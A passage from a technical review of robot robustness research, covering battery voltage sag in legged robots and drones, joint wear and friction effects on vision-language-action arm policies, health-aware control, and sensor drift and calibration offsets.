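S is the sum of the absolute torques at all the joints. V_nom is the nominal voltage, 51 V, and k is 0.0375 volts per newton-metre. The target voltage can't go below 30 V. T is 0.1 seconds, the time the voltage takes to cover about two-thirds of the distance to its target. If the joints together produce 400 newton-metres, the voltage moves towards 36 V. The simulator reduces every motor's standstill torque and no-load speed in proportion to the voltage, by 29% at 36 V.

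The team derived the values from the motors' torque constants and the battery's internal resistance, then tuned them until the simulated voltage matched logs of real jumps. They varied k by up to 50% in either direction during training and penalised the policy whenever the voltage fell below 40 V.

Before they modelled the voltage sag, the jump drew enough current to brown out the robot. With the model and the penalty, the robot had no brownouts in any hardware trial and completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 attempts. In the one failure, a hook didn't advance to the next bar. The policy still put a heavy load on the battery. During one recorded jump, mechanical power peaked at 2.11 kilowatts and the voltage fell to 34.7 V, about a third below nominal.

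The team didn't test the model and the penalty separately, so it's hard to tell how much the model contributed on its own. The penalty was probably essential, because the simulated motors get weaker when the voltage drops but the simulated electronics never reset. That made the penalty the policy's only training signal about brownouts. The team also doesn't report how often the robot browned out before the change.

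The model has two simplifications that would matter on other robots. First, it calculates sag from torque alone, but a joint holding still under a heavy load does no mechanical work and draws fairly little battery power. If the model's values come from jumps, it will therefore tend to overestimate sag during slow, forceful work. Second, the modeled voltage always recovers to 51 V, as if the battery never discharged. The team trained with torque and speed limits up to 20% below normal, which may partly make up for the missing discharge.

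### Letting the policy observe the voltage

Ongan and colleagues gave the battery state to the networks that helped train the policy, but not to the policy that ran on the robot. A policy might do better if it could read the voltage. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren tested this on the Crazyflie Brushless, a 38-gram drone with four rotors, in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026).

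The drone's firmware compensates for a falling voltage. It works out the voltage each motor needs and switches the supply on for the right fraction of the time, so a motor that needs 3 V is powered 75% of the time from a 4 V supply and 86% of the time from a 3.5 V supply. This works until the fraction reaches 100%. If one motor would need more than that, the firmware reduces all four by the same amount, which largely preserves the differences between motors used to steer the drone but reduces its lift.

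The team trained three kinds of policy:

- **Stock** could request up to 0.73 newtons of thrust, the default limit.
- **High** could request up to 0.92 newtons.
- **High-V** had the same higher limit and also received the battery voltage, averaged over roughly the last 10 seconds.

All three policies trained with the same simulated battery, starting at 3.45 to 4.20 V, so any advantage of High-V over High must come from observing the voltage, not from simulating it. This is the main strength of the experiment, since a comparison with a policy trained on an ideal battery would not have separated the two effects.

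The battery model needs no current sensor. It starts from the resting voltage and subtracts a discharge term based on the total load so far. It also subtracts several sag terms based on the motors' recent activity over periods from 0.02 to 6 seconds. A final term adds a brief extra dip when the load suddenly rises. On flights left out of the fit, this term cut the typical voltage error from 50 to 32 millivolts.

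In one task, the real drone followed a circle with a radius of 1 metre. In the other, it raced through twelve virtual gates and could choose its own path and speed.

| Task | Stock | High | High-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle at 3.36 m/s, position error | About 4 cm | About 4 cm | About 4 cm |
| Circle at 3.84 m/s, position error | 14.3 cm | 8.5 cm | 7.2 cm |
| Race over 20 laps | 106.2 s | 99.8 s | 95.2 s |

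The slower circle takes about 0.57 newtons of thrust before drag and steering, well within every policy's limit. The faster one takes about 0.67, which leaves Stock little thrust for steering. Most of the improvement on the faster circle came from the higher limit. Observing the voltage reduced the remaining error by 15% and accounted for about 4.5 of the 11 seconds saved in the race.

At a still higher speed, 4.08 metres per second, High did worse than Stock, while High-V did best. The extra thrust may be risky for a policy that can't tell whether the battery can supply it. But the simulator underestimated the errors at this speed, and the team couldn't fully explain why.

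The samples are small, with five or six flights per policy at each speed and three long races per policy. The team also flew only the best of three trained networks for each method, so some of the difference between High and High-V could be due to luck in training. Still, two checks in simulation suggest that the policy uses the voltage. Networks that received a constant 3.95 V instead of a measurement did about as well as High on the 3.84 circle. High-V followed the circle much less accurately when the team gave it a recording from a nearly empty battery while the simulated battery was full. In the race, a false reading made it 1.8% worse when the battery was low and had almost no effect when it was full.

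A team can apply the same experimental design directly to legged robots by training every policy with the same battery model and giving only some of them the voltage as an input. Robots like the Unitree G1 already measure voltage at each motor, but none of the running or climbing policies above received it.

Legged robots probably won't benefit from observing the voltage by the same amount as the drone. The drone needs about 0.37 newtons to stay in the air, half of Stock's limit, so it is never far from its limit. Steady walking uses much less of a leg motor's operating range, and Tytan's fixed policy walked until its battery was down to 5%. Observing the voltage should matter more for sprints, jumps and recoveries from a stumble.

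The 10-second average may not suit legged robots either. On a drone, it tracks how far the battery has discharged, while the firmware handles quick changes. A humanoid's jump can pull the voltage down within a tenth of a second, too quickly for the average to reflect. The policy has to allow for that drop in advance, and it can learn to do so only if the simulator models voltage sag.

A legged policy usually receives a short history of its own movements, while the drone's policy receives only its previous command. But on a low battery that history looks normal until the robot stumbles, so the legged policy still needs a voltage reading to detect the problem before then.

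## Joint wear, friction and backlash

Joint wear often affects slow movements most, whereas a low battery hardly affects them. Wear raises friction, widens the gaps between gear teeth (backlash) and makes the joint less stiff. An arm lining up its gripper with the rim of a bowl makes many small corrections and changes of direction, and friction and backlash interfere with both. The most detailed experiments on wear use arms, although walking robots wear out too.

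### What wear does to a joint

Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, use standard equations for these effects. Friction follows the Stribeck curve:

τ_fric = −sgn(q̇)·[Fc + (Fs − Fc)·e^(−(q̇/vs)²)] − σ·q̇

Here sgn(q̇) is the direction of motion, so friction always opposes it. Fs is the friction at standstill, Fc is the lower friction of a sliding joint, and vs sets how fast the joint must move before friction drops from Fs to Fc. The last term is viscous drag. In the larger joints of the simulated arm, friction is 3.5 newton-metres at standstill, 2.7 at 0.15 radians per second and 2.3 at 0.5.

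Friction is highest when a joint is at rest, so small corrections don't move it. If the joint controller has a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and friction can resist 3.5 newton-metres, a resting joint doesn't move until its target is 0.035 radian (2°) away. If wear doubles the friction, the target has to be 4° away. Once the joint starts moving, friction drops and the joint tends to overshoot.

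The backlash model keeps track of the motor's angle and the link's angle separately. Each side of the gap has a width B:

- If the motor gets more than B ahead of the link, it drags the link along at a distance B.
- If it falls more than B behind, it drags the link the other way.
- In between, the motor turns and the link stays where it is.

Each time the direction changes, the motor turns through 2B before the joint moves. Lee and colleagues set B to 0.05° for the larger joints in good condition and 0.75° for worn ones. In a worn joint, this 1.5° of lost motion corresponds to about 18 mm at a gripper 70 cm away. If the joint's only encoder is on the motor side of the gearbox, the joint controller measures no error during this rotation.

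The third model treats the joint as a damped spring that bends by an angle η under load:

M·η̈ + D·η̇ + K·η = −τ_load

M is the joint's effective inertia, D its damping and K its stiffness. Under a steady load, the inertia and damping terms are zero and the joint bends by τ_load/K. With the team's values, a load of 40 newton-metres bends a healthy joint by 0.4° and a worn one, with a fifth of the stiffness, by 1.9°. The worn joint also wobbles more slowly after a sudden change of load, at about 6.6 Hz instead of 14.7 Hz.

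### Why wear is hard to measure

Joint friction changes with temperature and load as well as wear. Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014), in *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, ran accelerated wear tests and measured friction while the joint turned at constant speeds. They found that uncertain temperature and load caused larger changes in friction than wear did. A joint that needs 20% more torque than usual to turn may have worn gears, cold grease, or a heavier load pressing the gear teeth together.

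A single friction measurement isn't enough to distinguish between these causes. Bittencourt and Axelsson built a model of how friction depends on speed, load, temperature and wear together, and took measurements at several speeds. They then estimated wear as the level that makes all the measurements together most likely. This can work because the causes don't all change the friction curve in the same way. Cold grease, for instance, mainly adds drag that grows with speed. They also calculated which speeds are most informative, to shorten the test. The estimates were reliable in simulation and in three case studies with real data, even when temperature and load were uncertain.

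An engineer checking whether a gearbox is within its specification has to know its temperature and load during the measurement, because a healthy gearbox could fail the check on a cold morning.

### RoboStress

Lee and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, RoboStress, to measure how much such errors affect VLAs. It adds the friction, backlash and compliance models, and a fourth model for gravity, to a seven-joint arm. An arm's controller normally adds torque to hold up the weight of its links. If its estimate of that weight is wrong, or leaves out an object in the gripper, a fraction β of the gravity torque remains as an error. The simulator applies friction and gravity errors to each joint's torque, and backlash and compliance to its angle, 500 times a second.

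The 40 tasks come from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks for robot arms. The team ran 20 episodes of each task and repeated them with three random seeds. The table shows the results for π0.5, a widely used VLA.

| Scenario | What changes from the nominal values | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | All four error models switched off | 97.0% |
| Thermal drift, backlash | Backlash rises from 5 to 15 times nominal | 83.4% |
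| Aged elbow | One joint: friction ×2, backlash ×15, stiffness ÷5 | 55.6% |
| Thermal drift, friction | Friction rises from 1.5 to 2 times nominal | 54.1% |
| Heavy payload | Gravity error ×4 and stiffness ÷5 while the gripper holds an object | 44.1% |
| Aged shoulder | The three joints nearest the base: same changes as the aged elbow | 43.9% |
| Aged transmission | All joints: friction ×2, backlash ×15 | 33.2% |
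| All joints aged | All joints: friction ×2, backlash ×15, stiffness ÷5 | 29.5% |

Friction lowers the success rate much more than lost stiffness does. Once friction and backlash have increased in every joint, also cutting the stiffness to a fifth lowers the rate by less than 4 further percentage points. The team also tested π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with one error at a time. It succeeded in 91.1% of clean episodes, 74.1% with softer joints, 68.0% with backlash, 36.8% with friction and 21.1% with the gravity error. In that test, the gravity error was present throughout, not just while the gripper held something.

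These declines depend on severities that Lee and colleagues chose themselves. They took the form of each model from earlier research on robot dynamics but didn't derive the multipliers from measurements of worn joints. An arm with fifteen times its original backlash in every joint may be badly overdue for repair, in which case it has a fault and falls outside SOTIF.

The team compared only the heavy-payload scenario with a real arm, not the wear or temperature scenarios. They replayed a recorded pick-and-place movement three times while the arm carried a bowl with 1 kg of weights, and adjusted the scenario's parameters until the simulated gripper strayed from its path about as much as the real one. The adjusted model reproduced the rise in error after the arm picked up the bowl, and it matched the real arm better than adding random noise to the commands did. This is a fairly weak test because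 the team had fitted the model to the same recordings.

The two thermal scenarios are the least realistic. In them, friction or backlash rises within a single episode of at most 26 seconds, but a joint takes minutes to warm up. Grease also thins as it warms, so friction in a joint usually falls during work. The scenarios are better used to test errors that grow during a task.

The clean condition is also a slightly misleading baseline because it has no errors, while every other scenario keeps nominal amounts of the errors it doesn't increase. Part of each drop in success therefore comes from the ordinary imperfections of an arm in good condition. That part seems to be small, since the team's adaptive version of π0.5 succeeded in 92.4% of episodes with five times the nominal backlash and nominal friction, compliance and gravity errors, compared with 95.8% in the clean condition.

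But the same policy's success rate fell to 65.2% when friction was 1.5 times nominal and everything else was nominal. Raising friction further during the episode, from 1.5 to 2 times nominal, reduced success only to 60.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurs between 1 and 1.5 times nominal friction. A real arm with 50% more friction than the team assumed could already suffer most of this drop when it leaves the factory.

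Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, also tested π0.5 on LIBERO, but raised the friction of one joint at a time. At friction scales of 150, 200 and 300, where 1 is a healthy joint, average success fell from 96.6% to 61.4%, 57.7% and 55.1%. The effect depended heavily on the joint. At a scale of 300, the policy succeeded in 89% of episodes when the friction was raised in a wrist joint and 6% when it was raised in an elbow joint.

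In Jo and colleagues' experiments, success at the highest friction was within about 3 points of success with the joint locked for five of the seven joints. The motor may have been barely able to turn those joints, in which case no policy could have used them normally. This casts doubt on the paper's argument that a joint with high friction can still reach every position the task needs, and that the failures must therefore come from the policy's inability to handle the changed motion.

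### A new arm and a year-old arm

Lee and colleagues also tested two real AgileX Piper arms, one new and one that had been in use for a year. Each arm attempted four tasks 25 times. Three of the tasks were to pick up a bowl from different places and put it on a plate, and the fourth was to open a drawer.

The team measured how far each joint was from its target position one control step later, as a percentage of the command. This error was 32.9% on the new arm and 35.0% on the old one. With π0.5, both arms succeeded in 43% of attempts. With π0, the new arm succeeded in 40% and the old one in 38%. A year of use made little or no difference to the success rate, and more than half the attempts failed even on the new arm.

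The team trained a separate policy for each arm, so their results do not show that wear is harmless. They steered each arm through 30 demonstrations per task and fine-tuned its policy on those recordings. A person steering a worn arm watches the gripper and pushes the commands further until it moves, so the old arm's policy learned from commands that already included some compensation for wear. A robot in service differs because its policy stays the same while its joints age.

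The team neither ran the new arm's policy on the old arm nor retested the same policy on the new arm after a year of use, either of which could have measured the effect of ageing. With only 100 attempts per arm, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of up to about 14 points. Wear from a year of use can vary widely with how many hours the arm worked and what it lifted.

The similar command errors are also weak evidence about wear, because a large part of the error is normal behaviour. Even a healthy joint lags behind its target and sags a little under a weight. In the simulator, the error was 23.4% with all the error models switched off, though this figure isn't comparable with those for the real arms because the team measured it at the gripper and at a different control rate.

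The size of the error also poorly predicts how often a policy fails. Of the seven simulated scenarios, the aged transmission had the smallest error, 38.7%, but π0 succeeded in only 26.8% of episodes. With the aged shoulder, which had the largest error, 56.3%, π0 succeeded in 34.5%. Large errors may have little effect if they were present during training, while even a small error can make the attempt fail if it occurs as the gripper closes.

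### Training with noise

The simplest remedy is to disturb the commands during training and hope that the policy learns to tolerate errors in general. Lee and colleagues tried this with random noise added to the gripper's commanded movement, and with a method called RobustVLA, which finds the small disturbance that harms the policy most and trains against it.

Neither random noise nor RobustVLA helped consistently. Averaged over the seven RoboStress scenarios, random noise raised the success rate of π0.5 from 49.1% to 51.0% but lowered that of π0 from 41.7% to 39.8%. RobustVLA raised π0.5 to 49.8% and lowered π0 to 38.8%. Jo and colleagues found RobustVLA about 1 to 2 points worse than plain π0.5 at all three friction settings. RobustVLA did better on the real arms, adding 7 to 11 points, but Lee and colleagues don't explain why.

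This kind of noise probably helps so little because it is very different from wear. Random noise pushes the gripper left in one step and right in the next, and the policy can correct it as it goes. Friction resists every movement, especially the small corrections the policy would use to recover. Jo and colleagues found that the robot's movements under noise followed a clearly different pattern from its movements with a locked joint.

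*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLAs on eleven kinds of change to a robot's hardware and setup, including moved cameras, worn gripper pads and joints that respond more or less strongly than expected. At the highest severity, average success fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. Policies trained on visual disturbances were no more robust than others to changes that don't affect the images.

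None of these experiments varied friction or backlash itself during training, whereas Hu and colleagues varied friction when training their six-legged robot. The same method could be used for an arm trained in simulation. It is harder to apply to a VLA, which learns mostly from recordings of real arms, because someone would have to collect demonstrations on arms with different amounts of wear.

### Correcting the policy while it works

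Lee and colleagues' own remedy, the self-compensating VLA, learns on the job. After each short burst of movement, the system computes the difference between what the arm did and what the policy commanded, and subtracts it from the command:

new target = command − (movement achieved − movement commanded)

If the policy commands a 10 mm movement and the gripper moves 7 mm, the difference is −3 mm and the new target is 13 mm. The system then trains the policy to output something closer to 13 mm in similar situations. It updates only a small set of added weights, about 0.09% of the total for π0, and a penalty keeps them near their starting values. The method needs no reward or information about what caused the error. On the real arms, it stores the last 32 bursts of ten actions each, so the first update comes after roughly ten seconds of movement.

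In simulation, average success rose moderately, from 49.1% to 56.6% with π0.5 and from 41.7% to 44.2% with π0. With an aged transmission, π0.5 improved from 33.2% to only 41.8%. Success in the clean condition fell by about a point.

The real arms improved far more:

| Average success over four tasks | New arm | Year-old arm |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43% | 43% |
| π0.5 with RobustVLA | 52% | 50% |
| π0.5, self-compensating | 76% | 74% |
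| π0 | 40% | 38% |
| π0 with RobustVLA | 47% | 49% |
| π0, self-compensating | 72% | 71% |

Correcting the mismatch between command and movement recovered more than 30 points on a brand-new arm, and about as many on the old one. This is the best evidence that the mismatch, present from the first day, caused many of the failures. To check in simulation that the correction itself was responsible, the team kept the updates but trained π0 on its own uncorrected commands. Success was slightly lower than with no updates. They didn't repeat this check on the real arms.

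Correction helped a surprising amount, given that each policy had learned from its own arm. A policy that copies demonstrations may tend to stop slightly short, and the larger targets may move the gripper the rest of the way. If so, the method would help almost any arm, worn or not, and its success would be little evidence about wear.

Adding the missing movement to the next commands doesn't work. In simulation, subtracting the average error of one burst from the commands of the next lowered π0's success rate from 41.7% to 23.6%. A correction that suits an arm reaching forward is wrong when the arm moves back, and each time the arm reverses, the gears first have to cross the gap between their teeth. The retrained policy does better because it can choose a different correction for each situation.

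A more traditional remedy is a disturbance observer, a program that estimates the error from the joint's own measurements and adjusts the target before it reaches the joint controller. On one bowl task with the new arm and π0.5, it raised success from 48% to 56%, or two more successes in 25 attempts. Self-compensation alone reached 84%, and the two together reached 80%. However, this observer reacted over about half a second and could shift a target by at most 0.05 radian (3°). A faster one might do better, still without changing the policy.

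A self-compensating policy changes slightly with every update, which matters for safety because the updated version is not the one that was tested before deployment. Such a policy would fall outside ISO/CD 6135, the draft standard for earth-moving machinery, unless the maker froze the weights again before putting the arm to work.

### Telling the policy which joints are weak

A policy can also adapt without changing its weights, if it receives an estimate of each joint's condition. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give every joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply the policy's command by it:

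executed action = health × commanded action

A joint with a health of 0.7 carries out 70% of each command. During training, the simulator sets the health values at random, and a small network learns to estimate them from the last ten steps of observations and commands. The policy receives the estimates along with its usual inputs and can shift work to the stronger joints.

The team compared this policy with an ordinary one and with one trained on the same weakened joints but without the health estimates. The tests used health values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 in up to eight joints at once on the legged robots and up to four on the arm.

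| Task | Ordinary policy | Trained on weak joints | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 robot dog, flat ground (reward) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground (reward) | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie, a two-legged robot, flat ground (reward) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Arm, stacking cubes (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm, opening a drawer or cabinet (success) | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

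Training with weak joints helped only a little by itself, and adding the health estimates helped much more. A single overall health value gave 82% of the full method's performance, so knowing which joint is weak also helps.

In that comparison, however, only the estimator received the ten-step history; the policy without health estimates did not. A walking policy with the usual short history might infer a joint's weakness without an explicit health value. In *CAPABLE*, Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison with a VLA-controlled arm. They left the VLA unchanged and added a second network to correct its commands. When they locked a joint that had never failed in training, the VLA alone succeeded in 24.8% of simulated episodes. A correction network that received the arm's recent history as a whole reached 41.9%, and one of the same size that analysed each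 joint's history separately reached 59.3%. History and separate joint estimates each accounted for about half of the improvement.

The health values in Zhang and colleagues' experiments are also a crude model of wear. Multiplying a command by 0.7 doesn't reproduce the extra friction near standstill or the motion lost when a joint reverses. On the legged robots, the health value multiplies the joint's target, measured from its default posture. A leg joint with a health of 0 therefore holds its default angle with full strength, while a real joint with a dead motor would fold.

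*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) weakened the torque instead, which is closer to what a failing motor does. At a random moment in each training episode, one joint of a simulated robot dog dropped to 25% of its commanded torque. As the policy got better at walking with that joint, the simulator reduced the torque further, in steps of 1.25 percentage points, down to zero. The policy wasn't told about the failure and had to infer it from its last three observations. Two observations worked nearly as well, presumably because comparing one moment with the next is enough to show that a joint isn't following its commands.

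The policy also learned to change its stepping rate, and after a knee failed, it often switched to walking on three legs. The real robot, the 68 kg Kyon, kept walking on flat ground after the team cut the power to a rear knee. This is one of the few demonstrations of such training on a heavy machine, but the failures it covers are sudden and severe. The training included healthy joints and joints reduced to a quarter of their torque or less, but nothing in between, such as a joint that has slowly lost a fifth of its torque to wear. It also varied dry friction by only 10%.

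Some systems instead sort the robot's condition into classes. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, trained a network to recognise which legs of a Go2 have failed and switch to a part of the policy that specialises in that failure. In simulation, this did better than a single policy of similar size. The approach suits failed legs better than wear, because a failed leg is clearly different from a working one, while wear has no obvious point at which to switch.

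### Where a health estimate would come from

A simulator sets the health value, so the correct value is always known. Zhang and colleagues trained their estimator on those values and tested it only in simulation. On a real robot nobody knows the correct value, so the estimator would have to work as trained. It might well misjudge a healthy robot. By Lee and colleagues' measure, the new Piper arm fell about a third short of its commands, and an estimator trained only on ideal joints could mistake that shortfall for damage.

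Makers of industrial robots have been measuring friction directly for longer. Bittencourt and Axelsson's method estimates wear itself, but it requires knowing beforehand how friction changes as that type of joint wears out. *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics* objects that learning this takes expensive experiments on each joint, in which the robot runs under high load for months or years until it fails. A manufacturer with thousands of identical arms can afford these experiments more easily than a start-up with a new humanoid.

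*Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, a thesis from Linköping University, describes a way to detect wear in robots that repeat the same movement. It compares the distribution of recent measurements with the distribution recorded when the robot was in good condition, and a growing difference suggests wear. This method suits a welding robot well, but an arm that follows spoken instructions may never make the same movement twice. Its operator would have to schedule a fixed test movement, perhaps at the start of each shift, when the joints are at a similar temperature every day.

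A network can also be trained without labels that mark each joint as worn or healthy. Khoshnazar and colleagues train theirs to predict how far each joint will actually move after a command, which a robot can check against its own encoders. They tested the method on a real arm, but used software to hold the joints in place, so it has not yet been tested on a worn gearbox. It can also miss faults if the encoders are on the motor side, because they would register the motor's movement even while the link stood still. Lee and colleagues' method would have the same problem, and they suggest adding external sensors to measure how the arm actually moves.

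A health estimate that is good enough for control may be no use for deciding when to replace a gearbox. A policy needs only an estimate of how strongly each joint currently responds, and cold grease and worn gears may require much the same correction. A mechanic has to know which one is present, because the grease will warm up by itself within minutes and the gears won't recover.

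## Sensor drift and calibration offsets

A policy can often detect a worn joint because the joint falls short of its commands. A shifted encoder zero point doesn't produce a measurable shortfall, because the joint controller uses the same false reading as the policy.

### Noise, bias and drift

Noise is error that changes at random from one reading to the next. Bias is error that stays the same, and drift is bias that changes slowly. If a sensor has a bias b and noise of typical size σ, the average of n readings is typically wrong by

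√(b² + σ²/n)

With 2° of noise and no bias, averaging 25 readings (half a second at 50 Hz) reduces the error to 0.4°. With 2° of bias as well, the error never falls below 2°, however many readings the robot averages.

The difference between random noise and a constant offset grows when software adds up readings over time, for example to work out a robot's position from its velocity. Suppose the robot measures its velocity 50 times a second, and each reading is wrong by a new random amount of up to 0.1 metres per second. Most of the errors cancel, and after ten seconds the position is typically off by less than 3 cm. If every reading is instead 0.1 metres per second too high, the position is off by a metre after the same ten seconds.

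Policies usually train with zero-mean noise. The simulator adds a new random error to every reading, and these errors average out to zero. Because each simulated sensor is right on average, the policy does best by relying on it, and it never trains with a sensor that is consistently wrong. The simulator can instead draw one error for a sensor at the start of each episode and add it to every reading until the episode ends. Relying on that sensor then lowers the reward, and the policy can learn to use other sensors if they carry the same information.

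### A dancing humanoid that followed its own drift

*From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance. The policy used an onboard estimate of the robot's position to try to keep the robot where the dance required. On the real robot, this estimate drifts. A policy trained with zero-mean noise followed the drift sideways, which caused falls when the robot was balancing on one leg.

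For the third version of the policy, Shehata added a constant position error of up to 15 cm along each axis to each training episode, plus errors in orientation and velocity. In simulation, the policy's average position error rose from 0.13 to 0.53 metres and its reward fell from 40.0 to 34.9. The added position error was at most 26 cm in total, too little to explain the rise, so the policy had probably largely stopped correcting its position.

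On the robot, the second version completed the dance only on a foam mat with a person steadying it. The third danced unassisted on a hard floor for 22 seconds, with visibly less sideways movement, before it fell during a one-legged part of the dance. It is believable that the third version was better, but there were only a few trials, and the hard floor may also have helped, since soft foam made later versions fall.

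Shehata then reverted the noise settings to export a policy and didn't switch the bias back on, so all eight later versions trained without it. The omission is visible only in the saved configuration files. The training results looked like progress, because the simulated position error fell back to between 0.10 and 0.13 metres and the reward rose to about 44. The later versions completed the routine, but they had started from the third version's weights and used gentler choreography, so it's impossible to tell how much the bias training contributed to their success.

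The tenth version danced for 9.7 minutes without falling but finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. Shehata thinks it was following the drifting estimate again. The same policy had drifted less three months earlier. The suspected reason is a change in the robot's joint and IMU calibration, though nobody has isolated the cause.

A team can easily lose a robustness setting like this one without noticing, because simulated scores improve when it is gone. Comparing each run's configuration with the previous run's before training would catch the change. So would testing every new policy in the same simulation with the bias switched on, where a policy trained without the setting should score lower. Shehata already had an automatic check for exported policy files, introduced after the training software wrote wrong settings into some of them and made the robot tremble and fall, but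 it did not cover the training settings.

### Joint offsets in the legs

If a hip encoder is off by 3° and the leg is 0.8 metres long, the foot is misplaced by 0.8 × sin 3°, or about 4 cm. When the leg hangs straight down, almost all of this error is horizontal. When the leg reaches 30° forward for a step, about 2 cm of it is vertical, so the foot lands earlier or later than it would if the policy received an accurate encoder reading. Gear play adds further position error.

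A walking policy can keep a robot upright on ordinary ground despite joint-offset errors. In *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots*, Lu, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated AGIBOT A3 humanoid joint offsets of 3° and ran its usual walking policy. The robot stayed upright in every trial but typically strayed 1.2 metres from its normal path. After calibration, it strayed less than 3 cm.

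Robots have less margin for error on stepping stones. In *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing*, Fan, Flynn and colleagues (2026) built small infrared distance sensors into the feet of an ANYmal robot dog. In simulation, they compared these sensors with a perfect terrain scan centred on the robot's body, using the same policy for both. With accurate encoders, both sensing methods worked equally well over stepping stones and gaps. When the team added a fixed offset to every joint reading, success fell much faster with the body-centred scan.

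The body-centred system calculates each foot's position to look up the ground beneath it, so a biased encoder makes it look up the wrong spot. A sensor in the foot measures the right spot regardless of encoder error. This advantage is probably larger than the comparison shows, because the simulated scan had no noise and the robot's legs never blocked its view. However, mud can clog a foot sensor, and the team tested offsets only in simulation.

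### Calibrating a humanoid while it stands

Lu and colleagues' calibration needs only the leg encoders and the IMU in the pelvis. When a humanoid keeps both feet planted, they can't move relative to each other, even if the robot squats. Software can calculate the position of one foot relative to the other from the twelve leg encoders. If the encoders are inaccurate, the calculated position changes during the squat, as if the feet were sliding.

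The method searches for the twelve offsets that minimize this apparent sliding. It also uses the IMU's gravity reading to require that both soles be level and at the same height. The robot holds its feet in place in four stances (a squat, a lunge to each side and a wide squat) and moves through a range of postures in each.

On recordings that the team had not used for calibration, the typical error in the relative height of the feet fell from 4.26 to 2.20 mm on the A3 and from 8.03 to 1.43 mm on an older model, the A2. These figures measure consistency more than accuracy, because they depend on the same flat floor and the same model of the legs as the calibration. The gains were smaller in independent checks on the A3. Measured against a laser scanner, the robot's error in estimating its height while walking fell by 25.5%, but its horizontal errors hardly changed. The error in the angle between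 the feet, measured with motion-capture cameras, fell from 5.2° to 4.1°.

The method is also poor at separating the errors of some joints. The hip, knee and ankle joints that swing the leg forwards and backwards turn about parallel axes, so the tilt of the foot depends only on the sum of their angles. If the knee reads 1° too high and the ankle 1° too low, the errors cancel in the foot's tilt and show up only as a small shift in its position. On the A2, changing the assumed knee offset from −1° to +1° moved the estimates for individual joints by 0.6° to 1.9° but changed their sums by less than 0.01°. The correction can therefore keep the feet level even if a mechanic can't tell from it which encoder is wrong.

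### Walking without an inertial sensor

A policy can ignore a biased sensor only if its other sensors carry similar information, and for balance they often do. In *Blind Dexterity* (2026), Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 with and without the IMU. Without it, the simulated robot survived 90.4% of trials, down from 96.1%, and followed speed commands less accurately. The real robot walked and recovered from pushes without the IMU, although the team doesn't report how many times they tried.

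This works because under the PD law a joint's torque depends on the gap between its commanded and measured angles, so a policy that receives its previous command can infer how the ground pushes on the feet. When the policy received neither the command nor the IMU data, survival fell slightly further, to 89.1%, and the robot failed to recover in one recorded push test.

A missing sensor is easier to handle than a biased one. Bhatt and colleagues trained their policy without IMU readings, so it had to learn to balance using the joint encoders. Training with an accurate IMU doesn't force a policy to learn this, so the policy may rely on that sensor and fall when the IMU drifts, even though the encoders provide enough information to stay upright.

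### Cameras that have moved

Robot arms have a further offset to worry about, between the camera and the arm. Engineers measure the camera's position and angle relative to the arm in a procedure called hand-eye calibration. *RoboCulture* (2025), which describes a robot for biology experiments, shows how errors in this measurement affect the estimated position of an object:

position error ≤ (rotation error in radians × distance from camera) + translation error

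A 1° rotation error misplaces an object by up to 17 mm at a distance of one metre, but by less than 2 mm at 10 cm. This favours putting a camera close to the work. In *Eye-in-Finger* (2025), a robot handled LEGO bricks with deliberate calibration errors, 12 times at each error size. Without a camera, success fell sharply once the error exceeded 0.8 mm. With a camera in the fingertip, every attempt succeeded with errors of up to 2 mm.

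A VLA usually receives no calibration values, but it learns from recordings in which the camera and the arm's base never moved. In *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on four tasks with a UR5e arm and then moved the equipment by roughly 10 cm. The model succeeded in 92.5% of 80 attempts with everything in place, 60% of 80 with the camera moved, 40% of 80 with the arm moved relative to the table, and 30% of 80 with both moved.

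Moving the arm's base hurts performance more because the policy's commands are relative to that base. The correct movement changes even though the main camera's view barely does. When putting toast in a toaster, the arm reached for the slot's old position almost every time. Smaller camera shifts may be harmless. In simulation, the publicly released π0.5 performed just as well when the camera moved by up to 5 cm and 5°, probably because it had trained on cropped and rotated images and had a second camera on the wrist.

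Training with several camera positions helps some tasks more than others. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a real robot tried to place headphones on a stand using camera positions that were absent from training. It succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts after ordinary training on several views, and in 14 of 30 after training that also pushed the policy towards the same action from every view. With the second method, it succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and easier to see. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that new camera positions lowered π0.5's performance in simulation by 16 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for a model designed to work with different cameras.

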